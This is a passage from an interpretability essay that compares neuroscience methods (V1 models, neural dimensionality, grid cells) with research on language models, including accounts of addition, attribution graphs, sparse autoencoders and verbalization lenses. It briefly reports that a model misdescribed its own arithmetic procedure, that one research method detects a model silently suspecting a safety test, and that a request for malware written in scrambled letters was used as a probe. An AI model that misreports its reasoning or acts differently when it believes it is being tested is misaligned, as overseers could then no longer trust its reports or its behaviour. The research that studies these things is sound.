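This is a good defense of using simple stimuli to discover mechanisms, but it doesn't show that those mechanisms together explain V1. Rust and Movshon wrote that nobody had shown the updated model to fail on natural scenes, but they acknowledged that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so nobody had shown it to succeed either. They also allowed that natural images may be the only way to begin in higher areas, where neurons have complex properties and the circuitry is unknown. A companion article, *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005), argued for using natural images in the early visual system as well.

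A later survey of 60,000 visual neurons in mice gives some support to Olshausen's worry about sampling. As Technology Networks reported in *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably but more selectively than the model predicts, and the others didn't respond reliably to anything in the experiment. This last group might respond to something the researchers never showed. Mice may also differ from the cats and monkeys used to develop the textbook model.

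### How a simple task limits dimensions

Neuroscientists recording from many neurons at once kept finding that a few dimensions accounted for most of the variance in the activity. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) collected 20 such experiments on macaques, rodents and insects, and proposed that the tasks caused this low dimensionality.

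Suppose a monkey reaches for a target for 600 milliseconds, and its neural activity takes about 200 milliseconds to change appreciably. However many neurons take part, the activity has time to turn in only about three new directions. If the monkey also reaches at different angles, the same argument applies to angle. For several task parameters, the limit on the number of dimensions D is

D ≤ C · (L₁/λ₁) · (L₂/λ₂) · …,

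where L is the range of a parameter and λ is its correlation length, roughly how far the parameter has to move before the activity looks different. D also can't exceed the number of recorded neurons. If the angles cover 360 degrees with a correlation length of 90 degrees, the product is (360/90) × (600/200) = 12. For two parameters, the constant C is 2/π, which brings the limit down to about 7.6. Recording a million more neurons wouldn't raise it, provided that they vary as smoothly as the others.

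D here is the participation ratio, which counts dimensions according to how evenly they share the variance:

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …),

where each μ is the variance along one principal component. Ten equal components give 10, and ten unequal ones give less.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on two monkeys that reached in eight directions. The activity of 109 neurons in the first monkey had 7.1 dimensions, against a limit of 10.5, and the activity of 42 neurons in the second had 4.6, against a limit of 8.6. Within shorter stretches of the reach, dimensionality stayed about the same when they discarded up to two-thirds of the first monkey's neurons or half of the second's. It fell as the stretches got shorter, roughly in line with the formula. They concluded that activity in the motor cortex was as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allowed. That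 seems a little strong for the second monkey, whose activity used only about half the available dimensions.

The limit depends on the neural activity as well as the task, because researchers measure the correlation lengths from that activity. If the activity changed more abruptly during the same task, the limit would be higher. The theory still isn't circular, because activity can have far fewer dimensions than the limit allows. A low number of dimensions indicates something about the circuit beyond smoothness only in that case.

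Similar reasoning applies to the weekdays in a language model, where the number of inputs limits the dimensionality. Seven activation patterns span at most six dimensions around their average, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where each pattern consists of 4,096 numbers. Finding that the weekdays occupy far fewer than 4,096 dimensions would therefore mean little. The hypothetical week whose circle held 62% of the variance has a participation ratio of about 4.4, which is low compared with 4,096 but not with the maximum of six.

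Activity that spans many dimensions can also have a simple structure. The reaching task has two parameters, time and angle, but the first monkey's activity curved through about seven dimensions. An article in The Transmitter compares this to a printed page folded into a paper crane. Principal component analysis would reveal the crane's three-dimensional shape, but reading the page requires a method that can unfold it. Researchers who call activity "low-dimensional" therefore need to specify whether they mean that it spans few dimensions, like the crane, or that few parameters are needed to describe it, like the page.

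### Thousands of images and ten thousand neurons

If simple tasks kept the number of dimensions low, richer stimuli should raise it. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice as the mice viewed natural images. They showed every image at least twice and counted only activity that recurred, so that noise wouldn't add dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026), which reanalyzes the recordings, estimates about 30 dimensions for 32 images or gratings and about 1,000 for 2,800 images. A researcher who had shown only the 32 gratings would have badly underestimated what these neurons can represent.

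The variance fell off as a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the hundredth component had roughly a hundredth of the first one's variance. If this held exactly for 1,000 components, the first two would account for 20% of the variance, the first ten for 39%, and the last 900 for 31%. A plot of the first two would leave out most of the activity. The participation ratio, which Gao and colleagues used, would be only about 34, making the same activity look much simpler.

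The images' statistics don't fully explain the pattern. *The fractal brain*, a review of such scaling laws, says it appears to be a property of the visual circuits. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar power law in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for concentrating on the dimensions with the most variance. None of this shows that the animals use all the small dimensions, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses what the probe decodes.

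Individual neurons can also look messier when a task has several variables. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task responded to combinations of task variables, a property called mixed selectivity. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains why this can be useful. If each neuron responds to one variable, or adds up its responses to several, the activity stays in a few dimensions. Neurons that respond to particular combinations add dimensions, which lets a linear readout separate more groups of conditions.

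In the earlier example of four invented sentences, a linear probe on the two activations couldn't detect "exactly one of past tense and negated". It can if we add a third unit u, which is 1 for "She did not sing" and 0 for the other sentences. The score x₁ + x₂ − 3 − 4u is then −1, +1, +1 and −1, so its sign is correct for all four sentences. Of the 16 ways to label four sentences yes or no, a linear probe can produce 14 from the original two activations and all 16 with the third unit.

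Two properties of a tidy representation, low dimensionality and easy linear decoding, can therefore conflict. Adding dimensions makes more variables easy to decode, so an accurate linear probe isn't evidence that a representation is low-dimensional. The extra dimensions also seem to have mattered for the monkeys' performance, since Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

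Prefrontal activity can also be low-dimensional. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), animals judged whether two numbers were the same. Activity first combined the numbers with details such as their order, then represented the decision in a few dimensions, regardless of the numbers. Some neurons responded to a mix of variables and others to a single one. A researcher could have called the same region messy or tidy depending on which moment they analyzed.

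### Networks that navigate, with and without grids

Grid cells are among the tidiest findings in neuroscience. Each one fires whenever an animal reaches a point on a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Several teams reported that artificial networks developed similar units when trained on path integration (tracking position from one's own speed and direction). The task itself seemed to lead both brains and networks to the lattice.

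In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often grid-like units develop. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimeters in an arena 2.2 meters wide, but few developed grid-like units, even though one was enough for a network to count and the search favored settings that had produced grids before.

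Whether grids formed depended mainly on the format in which the network had to output its position. They didn't form when the network output coordinates, or when it output the activity of artificial "place cells", each with a simple bump of activity around one location. Grids appeared when each bump had a ring of inhibition around it with a particular shape, which real place cells lack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the place cells bumps of varied sizes and several locations per cell, as in real brains, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

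If the similarity of two place cells depends only on the distance between them, the main patterns are waves, as with the months. For simple bumps, the strongest pattern is flat, with the same value at every position. A suitable ring of inhibition makes waves of one length the strongest, and these can combine into a lattice. The researchers' choice of bump width therefore set the grid's spacing. Real grid cells come in several groups, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4, but almost all the networks formed only one group.

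Defenders reply that their theory predicts this dependence. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues explain hexagonal grids by combining such center-and-ring readouts with the rule that firing rates can't be negative. They also report that trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models. In a 2022 response to Schaeffer and colleagues, they argued that grids emerge robustly where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere.

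Schaeffer and colleagues had tested part of this by training 1,086 networks with a closely related readout, within the range where the theory allows grids. Only one formed grids as regular as those from the original readout, and two copies of it with different random seeds did not. In a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they maintained that such networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by other means.

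Both sides accept that the readout matters, so the broad claim that path integration alone produces grids looks wrong. The narrower claim, that path integration produces grids when combined with a certain readout and nonnegative activity, still holds up reasonably well. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that additional demands, such as correcting errors and covering a very large range of positions, might produce grids without a specially chosen readout.

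The dispute also involves a distinction between what a network represents and how it represents it. Nearly all the networks represented position, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect the variables a task requires to be fairly predictable across systems. They don't expect individual neurons' responses to be as predictable, because a network can spread the same variable over its neurons in many ways. The structure of path integration is well known, yet most networks solved it without developing the tidy grid pattern. Their representations may still have been tidy in some other way, since the study scored individual units for grids and didn't look for every other kind of order.

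### What carries over to artificial networks

Some of neuroscience's difficulties don't arise in artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation on any input, usually without noise, so they don't have to estimate how many neurons an electrode missed. They also don't need the other half of Gao and colleagues' theory, about how many neurons are enough to recover the shape of the activity. But complete access wasn't enough to explain how the chip worked in the microprocessor study, and tools that favor high-variance features can miss low-variance ones, much as electrodes miss neurons that rarely fire.

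The result on mouse vision doesn't carry over directly to language models either. It shows what one brain area does with images, and a language model could be simpler or more complicated. Researchers can still use the method, which is to work out the most dimensions their inputs would allow, then keep adding inputs to see whether the measured number keeps rising. For the weekdays, they could replace the seven bare prompts with thousands of ordinary sentences about time. If the activity stayed in a few dimensions, that would be much better evidence of a simple encoding than a circle through seven points.

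Rust and Movshon's division of labor would also work for language models. Researchers could use tasks involving months and board games to propose mechanisms, then measure how much of the activity on ordinary text those mechanisms predict. Vision researchers can now also generate images that look just like photographs while controlling each relevant property, according to the Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. The nearest equivalent for language models would be realistic text with planted variables, though it is hard to control one property of a paragraph without changing others.

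Neuroscientists cannot rerun the evolution of the mouse with a different readout, but Schaeffer and colleagues could retrain their networks, changing one design choice at a time, to see whether the grids still appeared. The same test would suit many findings from known-structure tasks, because the networks are small. For a large language model, even a handful of full training runs would be extremely expensive.

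## What has been found in language models trained on ordinary text

Few laboratories can afford to retrain a large language model just to see which internal patterns recur, so most researchers study existing models. These models learned from text that nobody had arranged around a known structure such as a board, a clock or a law of motion. Any tidiness in their representations therefore can't come from a training set built for an experiment, although it can still come from the questions researchers ask. For addition, two teams studied some of the same models and described their findings in nearly opposite ways.

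### Addition as rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark analyzed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They first ran single whole numbers through GPT-J and treated the activations as a signal that varies with the number. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The largest principal component increased roughly linearly with the number, over the range 0 to 99.

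They therefore modeled the activations for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because that wave was large and partly because people count in tens. A straight line combined with a single circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. (One of the nine quantities, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number, so only eight carry information.)

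Adding two numbers then means adding angles, as on the 113-hour clock. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with T = 10, start with 36 at 6 and 59 at 9. Their angles add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. The circle with T = 100 ends at 95 itself, but neighboring answers are close together there, so the circles with smaller T help separate them.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced a model's activations for that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original sum's answer and repeated the test on other tasks. The table gives the effect at the best layer as a share of the effect of copying in the original number's complete activations.

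| Task | Nine principal components | Nine-part helix |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 102% | 113% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% |

The helix did better than principal components on three tasks, including addition, and worse on the other three. The full effect was small for remainders, so the percentages above 100 mean little. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits anything. For addition, removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the number's activations entirely. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix to add, but may use other structure for other tasks.

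At the last token, where the answer appears, a nine-parameter helix for the sum worked better at some layers than 27 principal components. The comparison somewhat favors the helix, because researchers fit it using the known sum, while principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, whether or not it matters to the answer. Still, it is impressive that so few dimensions carry most of the information needed for the answer.

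The neurons are harder to describe. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The blocks of neurons in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the 4,587 most important neurons, 1% of the total, and fitted a formula made of lines and waves to each one's input. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 in total, and the fitted neurons performed roughly 75% as well as the real ones. The researchers also could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, so the rotation remains a hypothesis.

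Even within the single task of addition, the clearest account comes from the model that was easiest to analyze. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concentrates on GPT-J because its neurons have a simpler design, although GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right and Llama-3.1-8B got 98%. The helix that represents the sum mattered less in Llama.

### Addition as many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, but concentrated on Llama-3-8B. They used all four basic operations. To find which parts of the model matter for a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they patched one part at a time from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and measured how far the model's probabilities moved from 158 toward 38. The parts they kept accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Linear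 probes could read the answer accurately only at the last token, from layer 16 on, which suggested that neurons in the later layers were writing it there.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. One of them was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even, or when a number fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that most activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. They inspected some of the remaining neurons and could not clearly identify a pattern.

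Removing all the neurons assigned to one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. This partial drop is expected if the model uses a bag of heuristics, because each answer would then depend on several rules. Removing neurons from all the rules relevant to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant rules.

On average, prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The errors therefore didn't come from a lack of rules for those prompts. In snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000, the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. By contrast, the small networks that learned modular addition memorized answers first and developed a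 compact method later.

This account explains which inputs activate a neuron, but not how the neuron computes its rule from the encodings of the two numbers. People also came up with the list of rules by looking at plots of the neurons' activity. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed human categories, and a neuron that overlaps 60% with a category may be doing something else.

### How far the two accounts conflict

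The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron whose input follows a wave of period 2 in the first number is active for either even or odd numbers. One whose input follows a wave of period 100 in the sum is active for a broad range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify both as heuristics, so the helix could be the encoding that the heuristics use. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one method among several, and Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as part of a more complex mechanism.

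Researchers still disagree about whether one short description generates the many rules, as a single rule generates all 1,036 patterns for legal moves in Othello. If waves with four periods fully predicted the neurons, the bag of heuristics would reduce to a few lines of trigonometry. The fitted waves kept only about three-quarters of the performance, so the short description covers much of the computation but misses a good deal.

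Using another method, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reached a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses something like a memorized table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the model answers 95. This account combines the two earlier ones, because the last digit depends on an exact repeating pattern and the rough size depends on approximate rules.

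When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The analysis found no such procedure, so a model's own explanation can't serve as ground truth even for a two-digit sum.

The most useful evidence on task choice came from ordinary documents. Lindsey and colleagues looked at which texts activated the entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Some were tables of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so adding 36 to 59 gives the last two digits of the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

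Researchers discovered the mechanism using an artificial task, then found it again in these texts, which nobody had designed as arithmetic problems. Rust and Movshon recommended a similar approach for studying vision. However, the mechanism explains only one step. Researchers do not yet know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

### Maps, dates and line breaks

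In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines. Nonlinear probes did little better, which suggests that most of the accessible information about these variables was already in linear form. Some of this structure comes directly from word statistics, which can also produce the circular representations of months and weekdays.

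A 2025 study by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a task less like a classroom exercise. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model predicting such text has to work out when the next word won't fit. The study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents this count along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads transform the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width. The count is a latent variable that helps predict real text, and the model learned to track it without being given it.

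In each of these studies, researchers could name the variable. They see the curve for line length by averaging activations over many texts with the same character count, which requires knowing the count and removes whatever else the activations encode. Engels and colleagues are a partial exception because they searched for groups of related dictionary entries without choosing weekdays beforehand, but they still had to recognize what the resulting circle represented.

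These studies show that training on ordinary text can produce tidy representations, including ones that models use. They can't show how common such representations are, because researchers start with a place name, a date or a count and look for its encoding. Estimating that requires studies that also count the searches that find no tidy encoding.

### When attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues provide one of the few such counts, estimating that their method gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say their published examples are successes and call them a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

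The method replaces the model's neurons with 30 million dictionary entries, trained to reproduce the neurons' output with only a few active at once. For a given prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph, in which points are active entries and lines show how they influence one another and the next word. Extra points called error nodes stand for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Researchers remove the less important points, group the rest by meaning, and test the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

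For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entries for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorized the answer. They found several such parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied.

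Prompts fail for different reasons, and a failure doesn't always mean that the model is doing something messy:

- The graph may miss the important step because it treats attention as fixed. After a sentence about Aunt Sally, a model should complete "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model looked there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it likewise fails to explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.
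- The dictionary may not cover the input. For a request for malicious software written in scrambled letters, almost all the points on the scrambled words were error nodes.
- The explanation may depend on an entry that is inactive. Claude's default is to decline questions about people, and entries for familiar names switch that default off. A graph of active entries alone would leave out the part that matters.
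- The graph may simply be too complicated to summarize.

The first example is a case of induction, one of the best-understood mechanisms in the field. Attribution graphs do not show it even though its explanation is short, so the share of prompts with tidy explanations could be higher than a quarter.

It could also be lower, because a satisfying graph may be far from complete. In their graph for one acronym, researchers could account for 87% of the input to the important points by keeping 236 points, 70% by keeping 55, and 58% by keeping 27, which gave the most readable version. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their most consistent finding was how complex the computation is, even for simple prompts.

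Suppose that w is the share of satisfying cases in which the tidy story is essentially right, and u is the share of failures that have a tidy explanation the tool missed. The share of tidy cases among the prompts tried is then

0.25w + 0.75u.

If w is 0.8, the total is 28% when u is 0.1 and 65% when u is 0.6. The success rate alone therefore doesn't determine how tidy the model is, which depends mostly on the failures, the cases researchers know least about.

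Success rates also vary within the published cases. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found that dictionary entries for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active before it began the second line. Changing these entries changed how the line ended. But the researchers found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the dictionary lacked the right entries.

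The medical examples differ in the same way. When a prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, entries for preeclampsia linked the symptoms to the model's suggested question about vision. When the patient was a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, the model suggested a question about chest pain. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, it was unclear from the graph whether the model was comparing heart failure with a blocked artery. The first case had textbook symptoms and one obvious diagnosis, so it was closer to a known-structure task.

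Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the entries before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run those tests only after deciding which cases to study. These precautions limit the analysis filter, though they still chose the cases because they were interesting. Some tests also needed very strong interventions, and in one, increasing the activity of entries for unknown names didn't make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan, even at strengths that disrupted the model.

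The researchers also tested a broader sample. They translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which entries were active in each version. They measured overlap as the number of entries active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If 40 entries are active in English, 50 in French and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did, and more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This shows that the model's abstraction across languages extends beyond a few chosen words, though shared entries needn't be tidy.

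### What the dictionaries leave out

All of these findings depend on how well the dictionaries describe the activations. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 22% with an average of 235 entries active at a time. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B left 15% of the variance unexplained.

Even a small unexplained share of the activations can greatly affect a model's performance. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4 and replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a network can depend on a feature that accounts for very little variance. The missing part may consist of more concepts that a larger autoencoder would capture,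 or of structure that doesn't break down into directions. In either case, a count of interpretable entries leaves it out.

The entries also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only those values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 entries, and only 30% appeared across different runs. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failure modes.

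An entry that appears in only one run may still be valid. A model may encode more concepts than any dictionary can hold, and each run may find a different selection. There can also be several reasonable ways to divide the same activations, such as using an entry for "past tense" or one for "negated past". But on these figures, a researcher who finds a neat entry in a single dictionary has less than an even chance of finding it again after training another. Checking for the entry in a second run would be a simple test of whether it reflects the model or only the first run.

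If autoencoders find the variables a model uses, a few of their entries should make it easier to learn a new classification, especially from limited or noisy data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 datasets, including conditions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders did better than ordinary probes on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

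This result is stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against tidy representations. When a linear probe does well, the information is easy to decode, even if no single dictionary entry represents it. But the researcher has to supply the probe's labels, so the method again depends on variables that people can already name.

### Putting activations into words

Two methods from 2026 describe activations in words without a probe for each variable. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, it calculates

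J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The fraction measures how a tiny change to the activations at word t affects the last layer's activations at word t′, the same word or a later one. The researchers averaged this over word positions and 1,000 sampled prompts to get J. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens returned words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Other examples include a model reading buggy code and one processing suspicious search results. The lens was built using a sample of 1,000 prompts, but these examples are illustrations, so they don't establish what share of ordinary activations the lens describes well.

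The lens also guarantees one kind of tidiness, because every direction it uses is tied to a word. The vocabulary has more words than the activations have dimensions, so combining enough word directions could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore count only combinations of a few directions, and acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. Averaging may also favor simple cases. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, even if the model uses it constantly.

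Even so, the model as a whole doesn't look tidy. Most of its features lie outside the part that can be put into words using the lens, and the lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. When the researchers suppressed the verbalizable part, the model could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A fairly small set of nameable representations therefore seems to be important for complex reasoning, while a much larger amount of processing is harder to name. If this is right, researchers who study deliberate reasoning will tend to find tidier representations than those who study the rest of what a model does.

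In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn an activation into a written description, rather than a single word, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that the researchers train the two models together and judge descriptions by how accurately the second model rebuilds the activation. Anthropic says it pursued this work because the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

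An accurate reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the description is true. A summary of the prompt would also improve the reconstruction, because activations depend heavily on the prompt. Similarly, many entries from random networks were easy to describe because of the text itself. The reconstruction score needs no labels, so researchers can calculate it for activations drawn at random. However, one prominent application, detecting when Claude suspects a safety test without saying so, began with a topic that researchers chose for its importance.

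### A failure that researchers could count

Aghzal and colleagues chose to study one kind of web-browsing failure, in which a model tries to use something that isn't on the page. They analyzed every action from 300 browsing episodes instead of a few striking examples, so their figures are rates for that model and that failure.

Aghzal and colleagues ran into difficulties that show why methods from known-structure tasks may not carry over. Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as naming Italy instead of France. On real websites, a successful action and a failed one usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list of options, but the model then invented an action in only 38% of cases. After a single step, the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

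The relevant information was also available in different places at different steps. Scrambling the list of available actions affected the model's choice when the list was its only source, but in half the valid steps the model had used the same item before and could recover it from its history. Strong interventions produced errors unlike the model's natural ones. When the researchers amplified one block of neurons tenfold, the model wrote a meaningless string of letters and zeros, while its natural mistakes were sensible requests for things that didn't exist, such as a search box. Someone who checked only whether the action was invalid could have mistaken that block for the cause of the natural mistakes.

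The invented actions may still have a tidy cause. The model often seemed to choose a reasonable strategy before checking whether the website allowed it. The researchers could easily describe this pattern but couldn't connect it to a small set of parts. They used an autoencoder already trained on ordinary text, which may have lacked features for plans that arise only while using a website.

### What random sampling would change

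To estimate how often language models have tidy explanations, researchers could draw prompts at random from real use, decide in advance what counts as an explanation and how long to look for one, and report every attempt. If they explained 50 of 200 prompts, the estimate would be 25%, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 0.06,

or 6 percentage points either way. The quarter that Lindsey and colleagues reported has no such margin, because nobody drew their prompts from a defined population. When their method works, they say, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Two hours on each of 200 prompts would take one person about ten working weeks.

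It is hard to predict whether the estimate would rise or fall. Real use includes long conversations, half-finished code and questions with no clear answer, which would probably lower it. But most words in a text are easier to predict than the ones researchers choose to study, which could raise it. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model's computation that approximates its full output. In several models, a small part, mostly from early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next words, while the rest of the predictions needed more. A random sample of words could therefore contain many simple cases, such as the second half of a common phrase. Researchers would need to report results separately for easy and hard predictions, or the easy ones would dominate the average.

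This also affects studies that score only the most likely answer. A few parts of the model may be enough to rank "Paris" first while leaving out most of the computation behind the other probabilities. A circuit can therefore look compact partly because researchers test only whether it reproduces the top answer.

The same problem arises in sampling dictionary entries. A dictionary might have 1,000 entries, of which 900 respond to single rare words and are easy to describe. The other 100 are vague but active so often that they account for 70% of the dictionary's activity. If researchers draw entries at random, they will conclude that 90% are interpretable. If they draw in proportion to activity, the figure falls to 30%. If the dictionary also misses 20% of the model's activity, the interpretable share of the total is 24%. A researcher could honestly report any of these three figures for the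 same model.

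## Domains where nobody can specify the ground truth

For most of what language models do, nobody has a list of the right variables. Random sampling could therefore show how often researchers reach a satisfying explanation of a model, but not whether the explanation uses the right variables. Researchers face the same problem in biology, in games that networks play better than people, and in questions such as whether a remark is sarcastic.

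### What a failed search means

Suppose a researcher looks for a model's representation of argument quality and finds nothing. The model may have no such representation, or it may have one that the tool can't detect, for instance because it accounts for very little variance. The researcher may also have looked for the wrong variable, as researchers did when they first probed the Othello network for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours".

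Failing to find a tidy representation in a messy domain is weak evidence that the network lacks one, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong variable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the network has a tidy representation, and the tool finds it 90% of the time if the researcher asks about the right variable but never if they ask about the wrong one. In a known-structure task, a researcher who has the right variable and finds nothing can lower the 50% to 9%. In a messy domain, the researcher might have only a 20% chance of having picked the right variable. The tool would then find only 18% of the tidy representations that exist, and a failed search would lower the 50% only to 45%.

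In an online discussion of how to evaluate interpretability methods, one researcher attributed the difficulty to a lack of precise definitions. Interpreting a network means interpreting its numbers as something, such as an encoding of a car or a set of waves, and researchers need a precise definition of that thing to check the interpretation. Toy problems have ground truth only because people had already defined the important quantities. Mathematicians understood remainders and Fourier components long before anyone trained a network on modular addition, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a car, let alone an intention.

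The same discussion describes two methods that explain one cat classifier. One method indicates that the network relies on ears and whiskers, and the other indicates that it relies on eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to understand, but choosing the more sensible one would only test the researcher's ideas about cats.

The argument seems right about naming what a network represents, but it doesn't apply to every question about a network. For example, researchers can cover the ears in a photograph of a cat and see whether the classifier's answer changes, without defining "cat". They do need a definition to say what a quantity inside the network represents.

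How much of the ground truth people can specify depends on the domain. Biologists have named many of the variables that matter in proteins, genomes and cells, but they know their lists are incomplete. In chess, the rules determine who has won, but the strongest programs may use ideas that no player has named. With sarcasm or moral judgment, people disagree about the categories themselves, so a longer list of variables wouldn't give them an agreed ground truth.

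### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting amino acids hidden from it. Biologists have labeled the parts of many proteins in a database called Swiss-Prot, and researchers can compare a model's internals with those labels.

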